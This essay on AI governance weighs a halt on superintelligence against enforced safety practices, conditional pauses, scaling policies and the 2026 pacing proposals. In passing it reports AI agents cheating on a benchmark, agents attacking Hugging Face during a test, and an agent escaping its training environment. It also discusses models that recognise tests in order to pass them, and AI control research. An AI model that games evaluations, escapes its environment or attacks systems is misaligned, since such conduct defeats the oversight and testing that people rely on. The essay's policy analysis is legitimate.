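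In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI writes that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is too strong, because if capabilities advance at half speed and alignment research continues at full speed, researchers get twice as long to prepare for each new level of capability. Slowing down achieves nothing only if alignment research slows by as much, or if no amount of research would help.

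### The jump when a halt ends

Belrose's other main objection is that a pause could make the eventual danger arrive faster. Between 2006 and 2021 the computing power that a given sum would buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate it would grow by a factor of

2^(*t*/2.5)

in *t* years, which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train far stronger models than before. People call this stored-up potential a hardware or compute overhang. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps of this kind, because they leave nobody time to notice a problem and correct it.

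She was writing about pauses like the one in the 2023 open letter, which did not restrict hardware research. MIRI's draft forbids research into better AI chips and cheaper training methods. If governments could enforce that ban, it would remove much of the overhang. PauseAI now also suggests considering limits on hardware progress. But MIRI would let factories keep making chips, so there could be many more chips after ten years, even if each was no faster.

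Governments could also lift a halt in stages. Compute thresholds limit the number of operations, so they don't rise as chips get cheaper. Hypothetically, the limit could rise tenfold every two years, with tests at each step, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP over six years. Finke treats ending an agreement as one form of relaxing it, which allows for a gradual end. Belrose replies that politicians are unlikely to follow a careful schedule. Pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up.

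Her two objections combine in a simple way. Suppose that a halt lasts *H* years, that alignment research runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed during it, and that the overhang then brings superintelligence *L* years sooner after development resumes than it would have come without the overhang. The halt gains

*sH* − *L*

years' worth of normal alignment research. With *s* = 0.2 and *L* = 3, a ten-year halt loses one year's worth and a 20-year halt gains one. If *s* is 0.5, the ten-year halt gains two. These numbers are invented, and *L* would probably grow with *H* unless hardware and algorithms stood still too. Still, Belrose's objections do most damage to short pauses that leave hardware and algorithms free to improve. They do less damage to the long and thorough halt that MIRI wants. Against that, Belrose has a separate argument. She thinks governments are very unlikely to agree to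 such a halt, and that if they did, the global power needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

### Having AI do the alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research, a short pause might be enough, or developers might manage without one. Scher and colleagues say that AI companies have published no detailed plan for this. They think it would work only under one of two conditions, and they consider both unlikely. Either the first AGIs are already aligned and try to help, or they are misaligned and developers still get useful work out of them, which is the aim of research on "AI control". Developers would also need good reason to believe that one of the conditions held before they relied on the results. So they would have to solve part of the alignment problem before they could safely leave the rest to AI systems.

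Belrose suggests that if each new system is only modestly more powerful than the last, developers can use well-tested systems from one generation to help align the next, and never need to trust a system far beyond their understanding. But errors can build up. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, alignment would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers. Developers could improve those odds if they had time to find and repair errors between generations.

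The experiment with AI agents is a newer answer to the worry that early systems won't be capable enough to help. The agents were well short of AGI, yet they found useful training methods, so AI may be able to help before it becomes dangerous. The experiment is less useful for judging whether AI researchers can be trusted, because the agents worked on failures that a benchmark could score, and a few cheated anyway. A misaligned researcher, human or artificial, could do honest work on almost every task and deceive its employers only on a critical one.

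Automated research could also make a long halt more productive. Existing AI agents could spend years studying models that nobody was making more capable, and people would have time to check the results instead of rushing to use them. Inspectors would have to make sure that the agents weren't also designing more capable systems. The British bill would avoid that difficulty by banning automated AI research altogether, but the ban would also prevent agents from helping with safety research.

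Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end it early if the research went well.

### Making people more intelligent first

Soares and Yudkowsky would rather make people smarter first and leave alignment to those smarter people. MIRI mentions whole-brain emulation, or uploading, as one method. It would copy a person's brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think as the person did.

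Soares proposes this partly because regulators would struggle to judge whether a superintelligence was aligned, while the success criteria for enhancement are much clearer. An enhanced person should be able to solve problems that people can't solve now, and an emulation should behave like the person it copies. MIRI also expects enhancement to be much less risky than building AGI from scratch and to bring some of the same benefits.

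Nobody is close to uploading a human brain. Belrose, discussing the brain for a different purpose, says it has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and that scientists have no map of the connections and don't know how strong each one is. Electrodes can measure only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Genetic enhancement, if it worked, would take about 20 years to produce an adult researcher. This route therefore needs a halt of decades, much longer than a typical government stays in office.

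Yudkowsky doubts that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and this doubt applies to enhanced people too, though they would at least start with human values. An upload would raise further problems if its owner could copy it thousands of times or run it faster than a living brain, since it would then have some of the powers people fear in a superintelligence. MIRI's draft would allow restrictions on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

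Enhancement also helps only if a lack of intelligence is holding alignment back. If researchers mainly lack powerful systems to experiment on, as Belrose believes, more intelligent researchers would run short of evidence too. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from the future would contain simple ideas that work. If he is right, enhancement could help, because sufficiently clever people might find those ideas without the experiments.

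### If alignment has no solution

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks safety research has a slim chance of success, argues that people can't fully predict, explain or control a system much more intelligent than they are. He reasons that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would have to be as intelligent as it is. He also thinks complete control leads to contradictions. For example, a machine ordered to disobey violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys.

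These arguments work best against perfect control. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Safety likewise requires predicting only the outcome, that the system won't harm people. A machine that fails to carry out a paradoxical order hasn't hurt anyone. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will ever do a given thing, but engineers can prove such facts about particular programs designed to make the proof possible. No one knows whether they could do this for something as complicated as a superintelligence.

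If perfect control is impossible, nobody can meet PauseAI's demand for a guarantee, taken literally, and PauseAI accepts that the ban would then be permanent. Researchers might still meet the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending a halt, which require a consensus that safety methods work but no proof that they can never fail.

Nobody has proved that a good enough solution is impossible either, so governments would have to judge from the progress of research whether one exists. Suppose they begin 80% confident that it does, and think researchers would then have a 5% chance of finding it each year. After 20 years without success, their confidence should fall to about 59%, and after 50 years to about 24%. No proposal sets a point at which governments should give up and make a temporary halt permanent, though the American bill would make the halt on superintelligence permanent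 from the start.

A permanent halt would also have to survive every change of government and every improvement in technology. With a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement might not last as long as necessary. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves, whether or not anyone knew how to make one safe.

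## Enforcing known practices and pausing only under stated conditions

A government that doubts it could sustain a halt for decades could instead require every developer to apply existing safety practices, and stop a developer only when its model is dangerous and its safeguards are too weak for that danger. One country could start without a treaty, and people would keep most of the benefits of AI in the meantime. MIRI objects that nobody can reliably tell when to stop.

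### The case for making known practices compulsory

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made perhaps the best-known case for enforcement in "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), a paper whose many authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted governments to set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on their work, and gain the power to punish violations. The initial standards would ask developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results, and monitor the model after release. Regulators might eventually require a license to release frontier models, or even to train them.

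Anderljung and colleagues didn't claim that these practices were enough. They thought that keeping a released model from doing harm was an unsolved problem, warned that dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, and expected the standards to change as researchers learned more. So a supporter of enforcement can accept that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and still prefer a regulator that updates its standards as it learns to a ban.

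Enforcement is also useful under more assumptions than a halt is. If superintelligence is impossible or fifty years away, compulsory tests and incident reports still protect people from hackers and careless companies, whereas a halt would deprive them of a great deal for no benefit. If superintelligence is close, a government that already licenses developers knows where the large data centres are, employs people who understand the models, and has the legal power to stop a training run, all of which it would need for a halt.

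A licensing law can have the same effect as a halt, at least in one country, if it requires developers to prove that their models are safe. A supporter of enforcement could therefore tell MIRI that a strict licensing law will produce the stop it wants if the knowledge gap is as wide as it believes, and will permit safe systems if the gap is narrower.

Existing law is much weaker than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the law largely lets the developer decide what goes in the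 plan, and no official has to approve a model before release.

According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, give the law one document and keep another "for real". He wants compulsory risk reports, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. In the risk model, a law requiring such reports might raise *a*, the share of known practices that developers apply, by less than one would expect from the number of published reports.

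Several proposals before Congress would give officials more power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep a strong security programme. The government could step in when a system posed an imminent threat of mass casualties or severe economic harm.

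The word "imminent" matters. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Officials would therefore need evidence of danger, and a model would stay on the market if nobody knew enough to say whether it was dangerous, whereas a strict licence would keep it off.

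### How a conditional pause works

A conditional pause requires deciding in advance which capability to measure, what threshold to set, and which safeguard would make exceeding it acceptable. The developer then trains a model, measures that capability, and continues if the result is below the threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the developer must have the safeguard in place or stop until it does.

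Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would belong to the third level, which required much tighter security against theft of the weights and, before release, protections against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't meet the requirements for a level.

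Developers can't test continuously, so the threshold needs a margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model barely passes one test, its successor may have had almost four times the effective compute by the next, so the threshold has to be at least that far below the dangerous level of capability. Nobody knows how much capability a fourfold increase will bring, so the margin is also a guess.

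In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The company treated an inconclusive test as a sign of danger, but didn't have to pause because it had already prepared the safeguards. Supporters can argue that the policy worked as intended. This was a rather easy case, though, since engineers know how to build filters and guard files. A threshold that required the model to reliably share its makers' goals would be much harder to satisfy.

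### The argument over scaling policies in 2023

Anthropic's policy started an argument among people who mostly agreed about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who had been a researcher at MIRI for three years before he joined Anthropic and helped draft the policy, defended it that October in "RSPs are pauses done right". He faulted most calls for a pause for not saying what would have to happen before development could resume, which a scaling policy states from the start. He also argued that companies might agree to such a policy because it doesn't require them to stop developing models that everyone thinks are harmless, and that governments could later turn the promises into law.

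Paul Christiano, whose research organisation had helped develop the idea, was more guarded. In "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation" he wrote that even very good policies would leave a substantial risk. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but would have serious drawbacks. He also thought governments were unlikely to impose one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure whether a pause in the West alone, with chip production continuing, would help at all. He wanted regulation and thought voluntary policies would make it easier to achieve.

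Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in "We're Not Ready" that the world would pause AI development immediately if the decision were his alone. But he feared that a partial pause might do more harm than good, and he backed scaling policies as a compromise that people with quite different views of the risk could support.

Christiano and Karnofsky conceded much of the knowledge-gap premise. They rejected the halt because they disagreed with MIRI about *h*, the chance that a halt would happen and last, not because they thought known practices were enough. Hubinger's case was also partly about *h*, since he thought a pause with stated conditions was the kind people could obtain.

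Siméon Campos, who founded the non-profit SaferAI, criticized the policies in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, then design their controls to stay below it. Anthropic's policy gave no such figure, so nobody could say whether its thresholds were strict enough. Campos also disliked the name, because "responsible" implied to politicians that the problem was under control and "scaling" implied that the companies would keep scaling. He preferred the name "voluntary safety commitments".

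Campos was right about the missing figure, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers applies here too. If a regulator permits one fatal failure in a million years of operation, an engineer can work out how thick a pipe must be, because there are records of pipes bursting. But an AI company that promised to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in ten thousand might produce a precise number that meant little. This is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate AI by acceptable risk, including those who consider 10% too high.

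### What a test can establish

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, both then on MIRI's governance team, thought AI tests worth having but described their limits in "What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do" (2024). If a model guides a tester through a dangerous task, the tester knows it can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with those prompts, tools and amount of effort. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while safety requires an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart added that tests cannot reliably forecast what future models will do, or assess the risk from a system that acts on its own and may have reasons to mislead its testers.

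Hubinger had already answered this before their paper, arguing that testers can train a model to perform the dangerous task as well as possible, rather than only asking it to. If it still fails after serious training, it probably can't do the task, unless it is deliberately resisting the training, which he thought only a very sophisticated system could do. For less sophisticated models, the result is therefore close to an upper bound on what they can do. He accepted that beyond some level developers would need to test a model's alignment as well as its abilities, and that nobody yet had a good way to test alignment.

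The question for policy is how low the remaining doubt must be before a developer may continue. Suppose that a wrongful stop costs 1 unit and letting a dangerous model through costs *D* units. Stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

1 / (1 + *D*).

If *D* is 99, that is 1%. Now take a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous before any test, so that the odds are 1 to 4. Assume harmless models always pass and dangerous ones pass each test half the time. After *k* independent passes the odds of danger are

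(1/4) × (1/2)^*k*,

and five passes bring the chance of danger down to about 0.8%. On these invented numbers the developer may go on, and the conditional pause has done exactly what its supporters hope.

The tests may share a blind spot, however. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models recognise every test and pass them all. The odds can then never fall below (1/4) × 0.05, a chance of about 1.2%, even after a thousand tests. The conditional pause would become a halt because the developer could never meet the condition for continuing. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its rivals is about how large this share of models is. Those who think it is tiny expect testing to clear most models, but the same rule produces a halt for those who think it is large or who set *D* at the value of all human life.

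Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating AI by judging models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They expect the result to be "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Such enforcement would be worse than none if the approval persuaded people to trust a system they would otherwise have stopped. But this depends on how the regulator treats inconclusive results, and a regulator that refused every doubtful model could hardly be accused of safety-washing.

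Testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about release. Had the system been more capable, a pause that began after the test would have come too late, so the conditions for a pause have to cover training, testing and use inside the company as well as release.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 centres on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and drops the promise to stop whenever safeguards fell short. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

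The new condition makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful. Suppose two developers each believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both continue, 9% if only one of them pauses, and 4% if both do. A company that pauses alone loses its competitive position and lowers the risk by only one percentage point, compared with six if both pause. Each would sincerely like a joint pause, but neither will start one. If the front-runner's lead is only a few months, as Bostrom and MIRI's governance team both estimate, a rule that allows pauses only with a large lead may never result in a pause.

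Advocates of a halt can infer that a company's promise to pause under a stated condition lasts only until that condition is about to be met. Anthropic changed its rule even though it had more reason than most to keep its word, since its staff and public image depended on its reputation for caution. Hubinger had hoped that public promises would pressure companies to keep them, but the pressure was too weak in this case. The change also supports Campos's view that the policies were voluntary commitments under a better name.

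A supporter of conditional pauses can blame the same events on the lack of a law. Christiano had wanted regulation from the start because a company that binds only itself is always at a disadvantage. If every developer had faced the same rule, none could have excused itself by pointing at the others. The February change is therefore much stronger evidence about voluntary promises than about conditional pauses in general, and it is no evidence about *e*, how well the known practices work. But governments also compete, and an American law that stopped American developers would invite the same excuse, with China in place of the rival company.

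Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made the same point as the critics. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, but argued that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

### Pacing the frontier

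By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for something between business as usual and a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the rate at which models improve so that safety work could keep up. He named the plan after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which his essay links to. Staff at the companies had pushed in the same direction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere among the forerunners of the later proposals.

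Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He defined pacing as developers taking enough time to align and protect each model, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. It does not mean halting training.

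He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about deceptive or power-seeking agents. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Now, he wrote, models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose makes a similar argument about what researchers can learn from weak models. It is a good argument against having paused in 2023, but it doesn't establish when to pause. Researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, so a developer could always find a reason to pause later.

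Amodei's plan began with evaluators from outside organisations such as METR working inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in parallel, and thought evaluators could check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether each company was keeping them (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). These checks address the problem of the two developers above, because a promise to pause if others do is worth little unless someone can check that they have. thezvi reports that evaluators have so far had less access than employees, mainly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

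The companies also meant different things by slowing down. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from misuse but not from a system that escapes from the laboratory, and a company could use the withheld model to build the next one.

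### Amodei's five rules

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed rules for Congress to enact in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule that ties capabilities to safeguards. The risk assessments would cover training and use inside the company as well as release, which closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests.

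The fifth rule would write a conditional pause into law. According to InfoCom, the government could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits unless its safeguards had improved to match. This goes well beyond the imminent threats in Anthropic's October draft. It would also impose on all companies roughly what Anthropic had removed from its own policy in February.

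The speed limit is the newest idea. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei likens this to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away, in a passage that Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes. Its effect can be estimated. If each generation takes *b* days to build with the help of the previous one, and the company must wait *w* days first, the most generations it can produce in a year is

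365 / (*b* + *w*).

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait makes little difference while building a model takes half a year. If automation cut that to ten days, a 90-day wait would slow the pace about tenfold, so the rule works best against the runaway case that Amodei fears. But it doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and four very large steps a year could still be too fast for any safety research to keep up. A company might also keep working with its older models during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed periods are too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

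Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, which, judging by the table, would do little at present. It also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than a hundred others will follow. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and said that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

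Six weeks is about a ninth of the one year Amodei hoped pacing would gain, and a seventeenth of two years. Anthropic also published no trigger for the delay, so outsiders can't tell what it would have to find in January to wait longer. Still, the delay counts against the view that companies will never slow down unless a law forces them. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before announcing the delay, and its shares rose by more than 8% that day. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost the company much, perhaps because it was short.

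Amodei rejects a longer stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise about safety. thezvi complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how he would discover that it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to halting itself or only doubts that a halt is feasible. If he said yes, he and MIRI would disagree mainly about whether countries could be brought to agree to one.

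Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI doubts that Anthropic will support its chief executive's plan. In October he had called the company's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the Frontier Act. He agreed with many of the proposals in the November essay, but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it included none of them. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong safety laws. Cimino had defended the draft by saying it was incomplete because the ideas in Amodei's first essay were too new to put into legal language. Anthropic can settle the matter by lobbying for a bill with all five rules, if somebody introduces one.

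### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman ask developers to agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold.

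The limit on capability would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because OpenAI thinks people could lose control of that too, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). People might stop understanding its decisions, or come to leave all the important ones to it. A technical solution to alignment would therefore not remove the reason for the limit. Altman expects the near-term constraints on progress to be alignment and monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. OpenAI admits that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

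OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because a model trained with a better method that needs a third of the computation would fall below a limit stated in FLOP, but its perplexity score would still reflect its ability.

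Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is a poor guide to danger on its own, and OpenAI wants other tests used alongside it. Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next word, so the score has no natural threshold for human-level ability. It also stays the same when a developer gives a finished model more time to think or better tools, though either can make the model far more capable. Companies would have to use the same secret text and count words in the same way for their scores to be comparable.

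Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested an international inspectorate and a cap on how fast capability could grow each year. It also described making a superintelligence safe as an open research question. More than three years later, OpenAI has added a way to measure progress but has not proposed a numerical limit.

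OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Altman had told Axios that month that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the pace from then on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). At the United Nations he said that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken at face value, this is a strict conditional pause with the burden of proof on the developer. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Those releases are consistent with their calls if the companies thought they had a strong case for the models, but nobody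 outside the companies has a standard for judging that case.

### ControlAI's objection

Critics of pacing say that it only delays the arrival of a superintelligence people can't control. In response to Amodei's September essay, Miotti asked governments to ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Pacing, by contrast, would slow all frontier AI without banning any of it. Sanders made the same argument as the critics, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator.

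This is a fair criticism of a waiting period. A company that waits 90 days between generations still reaches dangerous capabilities, and if nobody has solved alignment by then, the delay has only postponed the disaster. The criticism is less fair to Amodei's fifth rule or OpenAI's thresholds, since either would stop a developer for good if the safeguards never came. Their effect depends on what the regulator accepts as an adequate safeguard. If passing the available tests is enough, companies will keep going, and MIRI's complaint about blind spots applies in full. If the regulator requires a convincing reason to believe that a system far more capable than its testers will stay under control, development would stop at the first threshold where the rule applied, because nobody can give such a reason today.

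ControlAI's remedy has a similar difficulty. Miotti wants companies to continue developing AI for defence and business until it becomes a superintelligence, so somebody has to recognise that point before a developer crosses it. ControlAI's British bill relies on monitoring precursor skills such as hacking and manipulation, which inspectors would have to measure with tests like those in a scaling policy. MIRI's draft avoids most of these tests by counting operations, but as a result it would stop many harmless systems.
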